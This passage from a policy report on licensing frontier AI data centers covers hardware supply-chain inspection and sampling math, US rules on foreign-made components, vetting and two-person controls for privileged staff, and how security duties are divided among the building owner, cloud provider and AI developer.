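9. **Repeat after every repair.** The example facility replaces about 5,000 accelerators a year, which gives an attacker who missed the original delivery another chance.

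The SL5 draft also includes much of this. Its *Security Architecture Overview* calls for ranking parts by importance in an inventory, listing qualified manufacturers, and testing for counterfeits and tampering.

The electronic checks in steps 5 and 6 work well on some equipment and hardly at all on the rest:

| Equipment | What software can check on every unit | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Signed identity and firmware fingerprint | Extra circuits on the board; a flaw in the chip |
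| Network cards | The same on recent models; often only a serial number and version on older ones | The optical modules plugged into them |
| Switches | Signed startup software; settings that match the approved ones | Added hardware |
| BMCs | Signed firmware, checked by a separate security chip if the server has one | Flaws in genuine firmware |
| Power and cooling controllers | Often only a version number | Most kinds of tampering |

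IAPS warns that attackers may tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. A facility has far fewer pump and breaker controllers than accelerators, so engineers can examine every controller by hand. They should copy each controller's firmware and compare it with the manufacturer's copy, test the controller's behavior at the factory and again on site, and scan for undocumented radios. Reuters reported in May 2025, citing unnamed sources, that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters.

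### Standards a license could cite

NIST SP 800-161 is a guide to managing supplier risks, and the SL5 draft adopts it for hardware. Following it is evidence that the licensee buys carefully. But a careful buyer can still receive an altered server, so the license also needs standards for the devices.

A device that follows SP 800-193, a 2018 firmware guideline, accepts only authenticated updates, detects unauthorized changes to its firmware and can restore a good copy. This protects against an intruder who tries to replace the firmware, but not against a manufacturer that signs faulty code.

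In March 2025 AMI, whose baseboard management controller (BMC) software many server makers use, released a fix for a flaw that let an attacker on the network bypass the login and take control of a server. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. On June 25 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and gave federal civilian agencies until July 16 to deal with it. The flaw was the first in a BMC to be added to the catalog.

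A server with the flawed version could have passed every identity and firmware check, because the firmware was genuine. Step 6 therefore needs a list of firmware versions to refuse. CISA's catalog is useful for this, but CISA added this flaw more than three months after the fix, so the licensee must also follow manufacturers' warnings.

NIST's guide to validating the integrity of computing devices, SP 1800-34, describes how to detect parts swapped after a server leaves the factory. The manufacturer signs a list of the server's components and ties it to a security chip in the server. When the server arrives, software makes a new list and compares the two. The comparison would reveal a substituted network card if its details differed, but it might miss a card that someone altered before the manufacturer made the list. NIST's demonstration used laptops and ordinary servers, so a licensee would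 have to find out how much of an accelerator system the list covers.

All of these checks depend on a hardware root of trust, a small circuit that starts first and measures the firmware that runs next. If an attacker controls that circuit, the later measurements can't be trusted. OpenTitan, which Google helped start, and Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, publish their designs so that outsiders can look for mistakes. Publishing a design makes its flaws harder to hide, but it doesn't prove that the factory built the chip to that design.

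A flaw built into the accelerator is the hardest to find, because the chip would have a genuine identity and correct firmware and would look like every other chip in the batch. A laboratory can take a few chips apart and compare them with the design files, if the manufacturer will share those files, but the comparison is difficult because a modern accelerator has more than 100 billion transistors. Regulators shouldn't treat compliance with any of these standards as proof that a chip has no built-in flaws.

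### How many units to inspect

Opening an accelerator module, photographing it and X-raying it takes time, so the licensee can't do it for all 100,000. Suppose that a share *p* of the units are altered, and that inspectors choose *n* at random. The chance that they miss every altered unit is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, that must be no more than 5 percent, so:

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

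The table assumes each inspection takes four hours. The formula gives the first two rows. The last two rows account for inspectors never choosing the same unit twice, which matters for larger samples.

| Altered units | Inspections needed | Working hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 299 | About 1,200 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 2,995 | About 12,000 |
| 16 | About 17,100 | About 68,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 | 380,000 |

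Sixteen accelerators can hold the whole example model, so an attacker who wants the weights does not need to alter hundreds. Finding a single altered unit would take 190 people a year. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that tampering is not widespread, but very weak evidence that there has been no small, targeted operation.

The figures also assume that an inspection always recognizes an altered unit. If it does so only half the time, 598 inspections are needed instead of 299. If just one of the 100,000 units is altered, inspecting all of them gives a 50 percent chance of finding it.

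The chance of including an altered unit also depends on how the licensee draws the sample. Suppose the accelerators arrive in 20 shipments of 5,000, and someone alters 50 units in one of them. Sampling 299 units from the whole order gives about a 14 percent chance of including an altered one, while sampling 299 from every shipment raises the chance to 95 percent but requires 5,980 inspections. Inspectors should also choose accelerators from different servers, since the eight in one server probably came from the same factory line and traveled together.

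Every unit's identity, firmware, component list and settings need checking, because software can do this at little extra cost. Every accelerator should also run calculations with known answers for about a day. Guo and Tomlinson report that many defective chips pass manufacturing tests. Finding them early leaves staff with fewer accidental faults to mistake for sabotage later.

The licensee can sample the slow physical inspections of accelerators, network cards and ordinary switches. It should inspect every key server, administrators' relay machine, network encryptor and device that caps outgoing data. These are few, and one altered unit could do great harm. A condition might read:

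Before a device enters service, software must verify its identity and firmware if the device supports such checks. The licensee must physically inspect every device that handles keys, administrators' connections or outgoing data, and every power and cooling controller. It must also inspect a random sample from each shipment of other computing and network equipment. The sample must be large enough to have a 95 percent chance of including an altered unit if 1 percent of the units in the shipment are altered. If any unit shows signs of tampering, the whole shipment stays out of service until the licensee has found the cause.

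A single altered accelerator could still pass all of these checks. The cluster therefore has to be designed so that one bad component can't expose the weights, as the sample threat statement requires.

### American rules on foreign-made parts

These checks apply wherever a part comes from. US regulators have instead focused on origin, mainly through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC)'s Covered List. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and that equipment on the list can't get it. Models the FCC authorized before adding them to the list remain legal.

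The list originally named companies such as Huawei but has since expanded to whole categories of foreign-produced technology (see Badgi, *The FCC Covered List*, 2026, from the think tank CSIS). The categories are drones, consumer-grade routers, advanced robots and inverters that connect to the power grid. Of these, a 200 MW facility is most likely to need the inverters, for example to connect on-site batteries. Manufacturers can seek an exemption if they commit to a plan for US production. Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026) reports that 71 companies have received one and that reviews now take 24 days on average.

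Under a newer rule, in effect since October 13, 2026, the FCC refuses to authorize products that contain "logic-bearing" components from a company on the list, if that company couldn't get authorization for the finished product itself. According to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), the agency soon blocked a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter that contained chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. Nobody has published a complete list of the component makers the rule covers, and Huawei didn't include HiSilicon in its 2023 filing of affiliates. A licensee therefore can't rely on checking names against a government list and needs the origin records from step 2.

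The component rule has so far had little effect on optical transceivers, the Chinese part that matters most in AI clusters. These small modules convert electrical signals into light so that servers can exchange data over fiber. Quinn points out in *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers* that the rule covers transceivers only when a listed company makes them, and the largest Chinese vendors aren't listed.

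A broader restriction may follow. In August, Reuters reported in The Indian Express' *Trump administration drafts curbs on new Chinese data center components* that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models, to prevent data theft, malware and disruption. In November, the administration still planned to go ahead despite opposition from Amazon, Google and Meta, according to AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026). Transceivers weren't among the categories Steptoe listed on November 25.

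The Commerce Department can also review and prohibit technology transactions linked to foreign adversaries, under a rule described in Perkins Coie's *Department Of Commerce Adopts Final Rule Restricting Tech And Telecom Supply Chain* (2025). But PYMNTS reported in June 2026 that the department had not finalized any rule specifically for data centers.

IAPS found that AI data centers depend on some components made in China, which gives attackers a lasting way in and means China could cut off the supply. It recommends that governments first map these dependencies and then move production to more trusted countries. It considers Chinese-made hardware especially risky but adds that products from elsewhere may also be vulnerable. Rules about where hardware is made can't detect tampering with an approved supplier's product in a warehouse.

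If accelerators encrypted everything they sent between racks, an altered transceiver could interrupt the traffic but couldn't read it. Encryption still slows large training runs too much, so a transceiver's origin matters for secrecy as well as reliability.

### Few suppliers and an idle cluster

Chinese companies supply 66 percent of the world's optical transceivers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*. The article counts only two US companies, Coherent and Lumentum, that make the kind data centers need, and says they lack the capacity to replace the Chinese supply. The Indian Express also names Applied Optoelectronics as a US maker, but one more firm wouldn't solve the capacity shortage. John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that opposes the potential ban, warned that AI chips could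 sit unused for lack of transceivers.

Miller's group has an interest in the outcome, but at the rental price assumed earlier, delaying all 100,000 accelerators in the example by a week would cost $33.6 million. The administration has considered banning only Chinese modules that reach 3.2 terabits per second, which operators aren't expected to install until 2029. That would give other manufacturers time to expand, but it would leave today's modules in place. Moving module production out of China wouldn't end the dependence on China either, because according to Quinn, China also controls the basic materials in the supply chain.

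A single buyer has little leverage when it asks an accelerator manufacturer for design files, signed firmware lists or a factory visit. A regulator could assess each product once on behalf of all licensees, so that a manufacturer that refused would risk losing every licensed facility as a customer. That threat isn't very credible while no good substitute for the product exists, and it would work better for products still being designed. If a manufacturer doesn't provide enough evidence about a current product, the regulator could require tighter limits on what each device can reach.

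Inspection doesn't have to delay the whole cluster. Twenty inspectors working eight-hour days can examine 299 accelerators in about seven and a half working days. If a shipment of 5,000 arrives every two weeks, they can finish each shipment's inspection before the next arrives. The licensee could then sign off the servers in groups of 125, matching the segments of the management plane, and put each group into service once it passes.

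The last shipment would still wait about 10 days. The delay would cost $2.4 million if the other 95,000 accelerators were already running, but $48 million if the developer left them idle because it needed all 100,000 for one training run. The operator should therefore schedule smaller jobs for those days, and the regulator should agree to the inspection plan before the equipment ships, so that a dispute about sampling doesn't start while a finished cluster sits idle.

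## Vetting and supervising privileged staff

An inspector who signs off new servers could knowingly approve an altered one, and an administrator could switch off security protections. A license therefore has to specify who may hold these posts and what each holder may do alone.

### Sorting posts by what a person could do

A rule for certain nuclear plants, 10 CFR 11.11, offers a useful test. In FindLaw's text, the licensee must list every job in which someone could steal nuclear material or commit dangerous sabotage, alone or with a helper who has no authorization. The same test might sort the example facility's 1,000 badge holders like this:

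| Group | People | What one of them could do if nothing else stopped them |
|---|---|---|
| Weight and key custodians | 10 | Move weights, or change the rules for releasing keys |
| Administrators of servers, networks and BMCs | 32 | Take over machines that hold readable weights |
| Engineers who approve code for those machines | 10 | Let in a program that leaks or corrupts the model |
| Security staff who run badges, alarms and logs, or sign off hardware | 8 | Admit an intruder or erase the evidence |
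| Guards, technicians, cleaners and others | 940 | Damage a machine or attach a device to it |

The first four groups make up the 60 privileged staff. The other 940 need an identity check, a criminal-record check and an escort when they are in the halls. Fully vetting them all would be expensive and add little security.

The badge list is incomplete, however, because a researcher in another city can run code alongside the weights without a badge, and so can an AI agent. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* covers anyone who could affect a plant's safety or security electronically, even remotely. It also covers the officials who decide on access, because a corrupt official could admit others.

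### Government clearance

USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained*, a guide from a company that advises contractors, notes that individuals can't apply for a US security clearance on their own and that a federal agency or an approved contractor has to sponsor them for a specific job. The depth of the investigation depends on the post. Tier 3 investigations support Secret clearances and consist mostly of record checks, while Tier 5 investigations support Top Secret clearances and add interviews with the applicant and people who know them. A government official then decides whether to grant the clearance.

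ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site, gives the latest average times for industry applicants, in days:

| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 | 59 | 117 | 197 |
| Top Secret | 20 | 97 | 126 | 243 |

Official reports can make vetting look much faster than it is. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, gives a figure of 60 days for high-risk investigations, including those for Top Secret clearances. That figure excludes the slowest 10% of cases and the time taken to make a decision after the investigation. GAO also found inaccurate and incomplete figures in the 2024 data used to oversee clearances.

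The council estimates that about 80 percent of workers start on a preliminary determination, before the full investigation ends. Weight custodians shouldn't start this early, since the preliminary check relies on partial data and a custodian could do damage within a day. New custodians could do other work until their investigation ends.

After the decision, staff undergo continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal and other records have largely replaced reinvestigation every five years. These checks catch problems sooner, but someone still has to resolve the alerts, and the backlog of investigations into them tripled from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. Vetting staff at AI facilities would add little to the total workload. Fifty facilities with 60 privileged staff each would add 3,000 people, equal to about 2 percent of the 152,000 investigations already pending.

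The main obstacle is eligibility. As with SCIF accreditation, a developer without classified work has nothing for an agency to sponsor. Britain is more flexible about who may sponsor. The UK government's *IPSA Policy* (2021) lets accredited contractors sponsor their own workers, but again only for access to the government's classified assets.

A legislature could get around this by copying another part of the nuclear rules. Under the "NRC-U" authorization mentioned in 10 CFR 11.11, the government decides whether a private employee may have access to dangerous material, rather than to secrets. A similar authorization for frontier weights would let the government investigate the ten custodians without classifying the model.

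### The SL5 draft's five sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues propose a system that a company can run itself. It assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the position's access to protected models and critical systems. Everyone completes a "Private SF-86," a long disclosure form modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire. The company checks the answers against sources that a private employer may lawfully use.

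| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, SenL-2 | Basic checks; periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgment of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | More intensive than the levels below | Report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the person and their references | Give notice of travel; accept two-person approval |
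| SenL-5 (weight custodians) | The same interviews; intensive monitoring of work on isolated systems | Rules specific to the role; restrictions after leaving |

Each level adds obligations to those of the level below. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. In the example, the ten custodians would be at SenL-5 and most of the other 50 privileged staff probably at SenL-4. The draft leaves the exact definitions of the levels to a separate framework document. The task force doesn't appear to have published that document, so a license can't yet cite the levels as a standard.

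The bigger weakness is that the company could miss a foreign intelligence officer with a carefully built history. The officer would have a clean record and helpful references, and only a government might know otherwise. *Personnel Screening*, a later version of the draft from the SL5 Task Force, lets companies use either a formal partnership with the government, which it says gives the strongest assurance, or the SenL system.

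### The nuclear model

Nuclear plants combine the two approaches. The government prescribes the checks and supplies the criminal records, but the operator decides who gets access. The operator's reviewing official must judge a person trustworthy and reliable before that person may enter a plant's protected areas without an escort.

After the applicant signs a consent form, the company verifies their identity, questions employers from the past three years, reviews a full credit history and talks to references outside the family. It sends fingerprints to the FBI through the NRC for a criminal-record check. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist oversees a standardized personality test, followed by an interview if the scores raise concerns or the job is critical.

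Approval depends on behavioral observation, which requires staff to learn to recognize worrying changes in colleagues, pass an exam on it and report what they notice. They must also report their own arrests. Criminal and credit checks recur at least every five years, or every three for people in critical jobs, including network administrators and the IT staff who secure plant networks. People in those jobs also need a new psychological assessment within five years. At least every 31 days, a manager must reapprove the list of people authorized for the most sensitive areas.

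Plant operators share their vetting findings. Someone rejected by one plant can't enter another, even with an escort, without repeating the whole vetting process. Without such sharing in AI, a developer could unknowingly hire someone a rival had removed for trying to copy weights.

The NRC's approach is the best starting point for a frontier license. It can work without classified information, covers contractors and makes one named official responsible. Nevo also cites the NRC as a precedent and suggests that US security agencies develop the screening for AI staff. The FBI checks need a statute, though, because Congress authorized them for nuclear operators and AI companies don't have the same access.

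### Legal limits on private vetting

Without new legislation, a US licensee has to vet staff under ordinary employment law.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies when an employer buys a background report from an outside firm. The employer must notify the applicant in a separate document and get written permission, then give the applicant a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. These steps slow vetting slightly, but the copy lets applicants point out when a report is about someone else.

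**Polygraphs.** The Employee Polygraph Protection Act bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test, with narrow exceptions such as an investigation of a specific theft. The act doesn't bind federal agencies, so only the government route could include routine polygraphs.

**State privacy law.** Thiergart and colleagues' *Open Questions* asks whether intensive monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois. California requires notice and consent for many background reports. It also lets employees see and correct their personal data, which an insider might use to find out what the monitoring had detected. The state voids most noncompete agreements, so a SenL-5 rule against joining a rival would probably be unenforceable there. Illinois requires written consent before an employer collects fingerprints or face scans. Damages start at $1,000 per negligent violation,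 which comes to $1 million if the example facility scans all 1,000 badge holders without consent. An employer can easily comply by making consent a condition of the job.

Federal law forbids most employers from rejecting citizens, refugees, asylees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A separate law bars discrimination by national origin. A licensee could therefore be liable for adopting a citizens-only policy on its own initiative, but would have a defense if it were following a license condition with a proper legal basis.

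### Foreign nationals in AI work

According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. If 20 of the example's 60 privileged staff were not US citizens, requiring clearances would remove all 20, because normally only citizens are eligible.

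The SenL system could keep non-citizens and staff at foreign offices, but Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled what screening would count as equivalent for them. The nuclear rule admits foreign nationals. The operator must verify their immigration status and, if they have less than seven years of US credit history, document its attempts to obtain records abroad. Those attempts may produce almost nothing for someone who arrived last year, and a hostile state could supply clean records for its own agent.

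Some Trump administration officials call the employment of Chinese nationals by AI companies a security vulnerability. The concern is reasonable because states can put pressure on people through relatives at home, but citizenship is a crude measure of that risk. Naturalized citizens also have relatives abroad, and Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow for years, were American-born and held high clearances.

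A drafter could write any citizenship requirement into the regulation and apply it only to the ten custodians. For everyone else, it would be better to limit what their posts allow them to do than to exclude people who may be hard to replace, since many researchers need results from the model but not a copy of it.

### Why screening misses most insiders

Even an accurate test performs badly when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose one of the 1,000 badge holders plans to steal the model. The test catches 80 percent of such people and wrongly flags 10 percent of everyone else:

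True alarms: 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

False alarms: 999 × 0.1 = 99.9

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged people would be a real threat. A second, independent test of the same quality, given only to those flagged, would cut the false alarms to about 10 but raise the chance of missing the thief from 20 to 36 percent. Among the 60 privileged staff, a single test would flag about six honest people, even though the chance that the group contains a thief is only about 6 percent.

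Screening still helps a little. Someone who passes the first test has about a 1 in 4,500 chance of being a threat, down from 1 in 1,000 before it. But the calculation assumes that anyone who is a threat already has bad intentions on the day of the test, and in the best-documented AI case there is no sign that this was so.

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. He began uploading confidential files about its AI chips and supercomputers to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. A background check when he was hired could not have detected the uploads, which began about three years later. Prosecutors said that he hid his roles at two Chinese companies from Google, and that an intern used his badge to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China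 startup*).

In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, and in September sentenced him to one day less than 12 months in prison on the remaining counts. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. A sentence of under a year is a weak deterrent for someone who hopes to found a company on stolen designs.

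Three other cases have produced accusations but, as far as public reports show, no verdicts:

- **OpenAI:** In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer, for allegedly hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. PJ Media's *FBI Arrests OpenAI Engineer Over a Hidden Listening Device* (2026) reports that staff found it about two days after its suspected installation. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he improperly accessed model weights. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that prosecutors hadn't charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.
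- **xAI:** The company sued Xuechen Li, an early engineer on its Grok model, in August 2025. It alleges that he copied confidential files to a personal system three days before resigning, having accepted a job at OpenAI (The San Francisco Standard's *xAI sues former engineer, alleging he stole trade secrets* (2025)).
- **Google:** In February 2026 a grand jury indicted a former hardware engineer, her husband and her sister over alleged thefts from Google and two other technology companies. Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise* reports that the Google secrets related to its Pixel phones.

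These four cases, which prosecutors or employers chose to pursue, are too few to establish a rate, though supporters of a citizenship rule will point out that all the accused came to the United States from abroad. None of the public accounts describes a theft of model weights. The targets were documents and conversations, which a facility license protects less well. Alfozan might not have counted as privileged staff, since he allegedly needed only to get into a room.

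### Controls that don't depend on character

The sample threat statement requires that no single person can copy weights, alter a training run or disable safeguards. A two-person rule is the most direct way to achieve this. The SL5 draft suggests splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone, and requires at least one SenL-5 custodian to take part in any operation on the weights.

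To make collusion harder, the license should let software choose the second approver at random. In the example, a corrupt custodian with one accomplice among the other nine would have a 1 in 9 chance of drawing that person. Otherwise, an honest colleague would see the request. NIST's catalog warns about delays when safety requires an immediate response, so in an emergency one person should be able to cut off an account or stop a run, but restoring it should require two people.

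Least access means giving each person only the access their current job requires. People tend to keep permissions from old projects, so the nuclear practice of renewing access lists every 31 days is useful here. Short-lived permissions limit access further. If the 32 administrators had full powers around the clock, an insider or a thief with a stolen password could exploit 5,376 hours of powerful access each week. If each administrator needs those powers for ten hours a week and they expire after every task, the total falls to 320 hours, or 6 percent of that.

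Monitoring should focus on actions rather than suspicious personalities. A year of uploads to a personal account, or the use of a badge at the office while its owner is abroad, is easier to define than disloyalty. The administrators being monitored must not be able to edit the logs, so the eight security staff should hold them, and someone outside the security staff should review that team's actions.

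An employee's accounts, badges and keys should stop working before a dismissal meeting begins. Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps* discusses a case in which a dismissed employee still had access after the meeting. But if xAI's account is correct, Li copied the files before he resigned, so the licensee also has to review a departing employee's earlier activity and block bulk copying at all times.

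A condition could combine these controls with the nuclear checks:

The licensee must list every post, on site or remote, whose holder could copy weights, alter a training run or disable a safeguard, and review the list every 31 days. Nobody may start in a listed post before completing the regulator's checks. Copying readable weights, changing key-release rules and disabling a safeguard each require two people, and software must choose the second. Privileged permissions expire within eight hours. The licensee must end all of a person's access before dismissing them, or by the end of their last shift if they leave for another reason, and review their previous 90 days of activity.

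An assessor can test most of this without judging anyone's character, for example by asking one administrator, working alone, to try to copy a dummy model.

### Recruitment, privacy and whistleblowing

Strict vetting could drive away the people a developer most needs. A researcher with several offers is unlikely to wait 243 days for a Top Secret clearance, and may dislike questions about debts or foreign friends. Fewer people should be put off if full vetting covers only 60 posts and employers can accept each other's results. Nuclear plants may rely on one another's investigations, and the Performance Accountability Council reports that moving an already vetted worker within the US defense department takes about two days. Some engineers at Google already accept unusual restrictions, doing some of the company's most sensitive work in rooms where outside computers and phones aren't allowed.

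The privacy objection is harder to answer. Credit records and psychological tests reveal a lot about people who have done nothing wrong, and staff may avoid treatment for depression if they fear losing their access. The nuclear rule gives applicants the right to see and correct their information and restricts who may receive it. An AI regulator could go further by limiting psychological assessment to the ten custodians until someone shows that it identifies insider threats. Monitoring should cover the facility's systems but not employees' private accounts and devices.

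Measures against insider threats could also harm whistleblowers. NIST's catalog notes that disgruntled behavior and conflicts with coworkers precede some insider crimes. The same description fits an engineer who keeps objecting that a model is unsafe. A company could suspend that engineer's access as a security measure, and its monitoring might reveal who had contacted the regulator or a journalist.

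The nuclear appeal procedure offers too little protection against this. The company has to give its reasons and provide an impartial review, but the review is internal and the person stays locked out until it ends. A license should also require an appeal to the regulator with a short deadline, continued pay in the meantime, and a reporting channel that the licensee may not monitor. Access can remain suspended during the appeal, since wrongly restoring it could lead to the model being stolen. Staff should be able to describe a problem through the channel but not send weights or code, since the channel could otherwise be used to leak them.

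## Dividing duties among building owner, cloud provider and AI developer

The example facility's 60 privileged staff work for different companies. The developer employs the key custodians, the cloud provider employs most of the administrators, and the building owner may employ the guards at the gate. Each company may assume another is watching a particular door or account. According to IAPS, weaknesses whose defense is split among several vendors and providers are among the most urgent in AI data centers.

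### Three common arrangements

Security duties are simplest to assign at Google, which trains its Gemini models on chips it designed, largely in data centers it owns and runs. One company therefore controls the site, the servers and the model weights. Contractors may still guard the site or repair the pumps, but they all answer to Google.

Anthropic rents much of its computing. Amazon built and runs a large site in New Carlisle, Indiana, filled with its own Trainium chips, which Anthropic uses for its Claude models. In such arrangements, the provider's staff can access the building, the network and the servers' baseboard management controllers. The developer controls its code and weights, but the provider's administrators may be able to read the weights unless the hardware prevents it.

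When a tenant rents a virtual machine, the provider's hypervisor sits between the tenant and the hardware. A tenant that rents a bare-metal server controls the whole machine, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker with such access could tamper with the firmware that starts it. The provider therefore has to check the firmware whenever a tenant leaves.

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, resembles the example facility. Crusoe developed it and owns it jointly with investors, and Oracle leases the buildings and runs the machines that OpenAI uses. A building owner in this position has no login to the servers, but its technicians can stop a training run by cutting the power or cooling.

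The legal owner of a facility may not control it. In October 2025, funds managed by Blue Owl Capital took 80 percent of the joint venture behind Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. Meta leases the site back and manages the property, so a license issued to the majority owner would go to an investor that doesn't run the site.

### Shared responsibility and inherited controls

Cloud companies divide security duties with their customers under what they call the shared responsibility model. The provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides machines among customers, and the customer secures its accounts, settings, data and code. A customer that rents bare servers must also secure the operating system, while one that uses a finished application mostly manages its own users. For example, Esri's *ArcGIS Online FedRAMP Moderate Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM) Worksheet*,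 which covers a mapping service, makes customers responsible for setting up their users and managing passwords and other credentials.

FedRAMP lets one cloud service inherit another's security controls. A software company that rents servers, for example, can mark the fence as an inherited control and name the provider instead of building and testing its own. A template from FedRAMP (2023) requires a service to state whether each control comes from its own systems, the customer, both, or another authorized service.

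The provider gives its customers a responsibility matrix, which lists the controls and who performs them. *Update to our Customer Responsibility Matrix (CRM)* (2021) describes the matrix for cloud.gov, a US government hosting platform. This matrix assigns each control to the platform, the customer or both, and shows which ones a customer can inherit fully or only in part. According to slides from NIST, a customer doesn't need a matrix if it is allowed to read the provider's complete security plan in the right format. The building owner, cloud provider and AI developer at an AI facility would probably still need one, because each has secrets it wouldn't want to reveal by sharing its plan.

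A license should copy FedRAMP's rule that a service can inherit controls only from another authorized service. The service stays fully responsible for all other controls, even if someone else does the work. In the example, the cloud provider would remain responsible for the fence unless the building owner's service was also authorized. FedRAMP (2026) also stopped accepting applications submitted by third parties on a provider's behalf, because these had caused confusion about who was responsible for the contents.

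FedRAMP's 2023 template requires an independent assessor to test the provider's part, but leaves the customer's part to the federal agency that uses the service. In the example, the customer is a private developer that holds the keys, so the regulator would have to require an independent test of the developer's part as well.

FedRAMP has since replaced the main plan the template belonged to with a shorter overview, according to FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026). Under FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), a provider must explain how and why it uses each relevant outside resource and how it limits the possible harm. Since November 2, 2026, the program's public marketplace has listed these resources, separating certified from uncertified ones, according to FedRAMP (2026). A frontier regulator should collect the same list but keep it confidential, because an attacker could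 use it to decide which small supplier to approach first.

### The three-way trust problem

Guo and Tomlinson describe a "Trust Dilemma" among users, model owners and data center operators. Users want their data kept private, model owners want to protect their weights and algorithms, and operators want protection from malicious code that a tenant might run. These aims conflict because the operator can't check whether a tenant's work is harmless if the chips hide it.

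Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what each party controls, what the others trust it to do and what it must never hold. The platform operator, for example, runs the servers, firmware and network. The others trust it to keep the service available and to keep sensitive content out of its logs, but it must never hold the model keys or readable weights. The parties agree on signed software, permitted network paths, logging rules and the conditions for releasing a key, and they usually don't need to read each other's code.

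Nvidia concedes that this doesn't stop the operator from shutting the model down. It also doesn't protect against physical attack, a compromised key-release administrator or malicious software from the model's own provider.

Nvidia's list of seven parties doesn't include a building owner. Adding the owner to users, developer and operator raises the number of relationships from three to six. It also brings in the company best placed to prevent a physical attack or accidentally allow one.

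### A matrix for the example facility

In the matrix below, each duty has one accountable company, although the others may do part of the work.

| Duty | Accountable | What the others do | Evidence it owes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence and outer alarms | Building owner | Cloud provider reports faults | Quarterly alarm tests; response times from drills |
| Hall access | Cloud provider | Owner maintains the doors | Weekly list of entries, escorts and opened racks |
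| BMC firmware | Cloud provider | Developer withholds keys from servers with unsafe versions | Daily signed list of versions |
| Network exit | Cloud provider | Developer gives notice of large transfers | Live traffic totals; results of exfiltration tests |
| Keys | Developer | Cloud provider co-signs new servers | List of servers that received a key; changes to the release rules |
| Privileged staff | Cloud provider | Each company supplies its own staff's records | Access list, renewed every 31 days |
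| Incident detection | Cloud provider | Both send their alarms to one control room | Every relevant alarm within 15 minutes |

Building owners may object to the second row because it takes away their say over who enters part of their building. But the cloud provider's technicians open the racks, so the provider is better placed to notice a visitor who shouldn't be there. The developer can also compare the weekly list with its own records. If a rack is listed as opened but its servers kept receiving keys, either the list is wrong or the rule on opened servers has failed.

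The cloud provider should be able to reject anyone for a privileged role, but it should not be able to choose the developer's key custodians. That power would let it put its own people in charge of keys it isn't supposed to hold.

A single control room matters because warnings travel slowly along a chain of contracts. If each company had 24 hours to pass on an alarm, one raised by the owner's contractor could take three days to go through the owner and the cloud provider to the developer. In that time, a thief could send out a third of the compressed weights at the 1.3 Mbit/s cap calculated earlier.

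### Outside firms and blind spots

If the cloud provider hires a fourth firm to run its network at night, that firm's staff would have to work on site, because the license would let administrators connect only from the accredited inner zone. Their employer could still dismiss someone on a Friday and not tell the provider until Monday. NIST's control on external personnel requires the firm to report departures but leaves the deadline blank. The license should require notice before the dismissal and count the firm's staff among the provider's privileged staff. Software that picks the second approver for a sensitive action shouldn't choose someone from the same outside firm as the first.

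The chip vendor's repair technician is harder to exclude, because the vendor may be the only company that can diagnose some faults. The technician might bring a laptop and want to remove the failed part. FedRAMP's control list for Class D covers inspecting maintenance tools, preventing the removal of equipment and supervising maintenance staff who lack the required access. The cloud provider should be responsible for all three. It should also supply the technician's laptop and negotiate a warranty that lets the vendor examine failed parts on site.

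The AI developer's contract is with the cloud provider, not the building owner, so the owner can turn the developer's inspectors away, perhaps with good reason if other tenants share the site. One independent report that all three companies can rely on would be enough for routine checks. After a serious incident, the developer needs to inspect the damage for itself, and both the lease and the cloud contract should give it that right.

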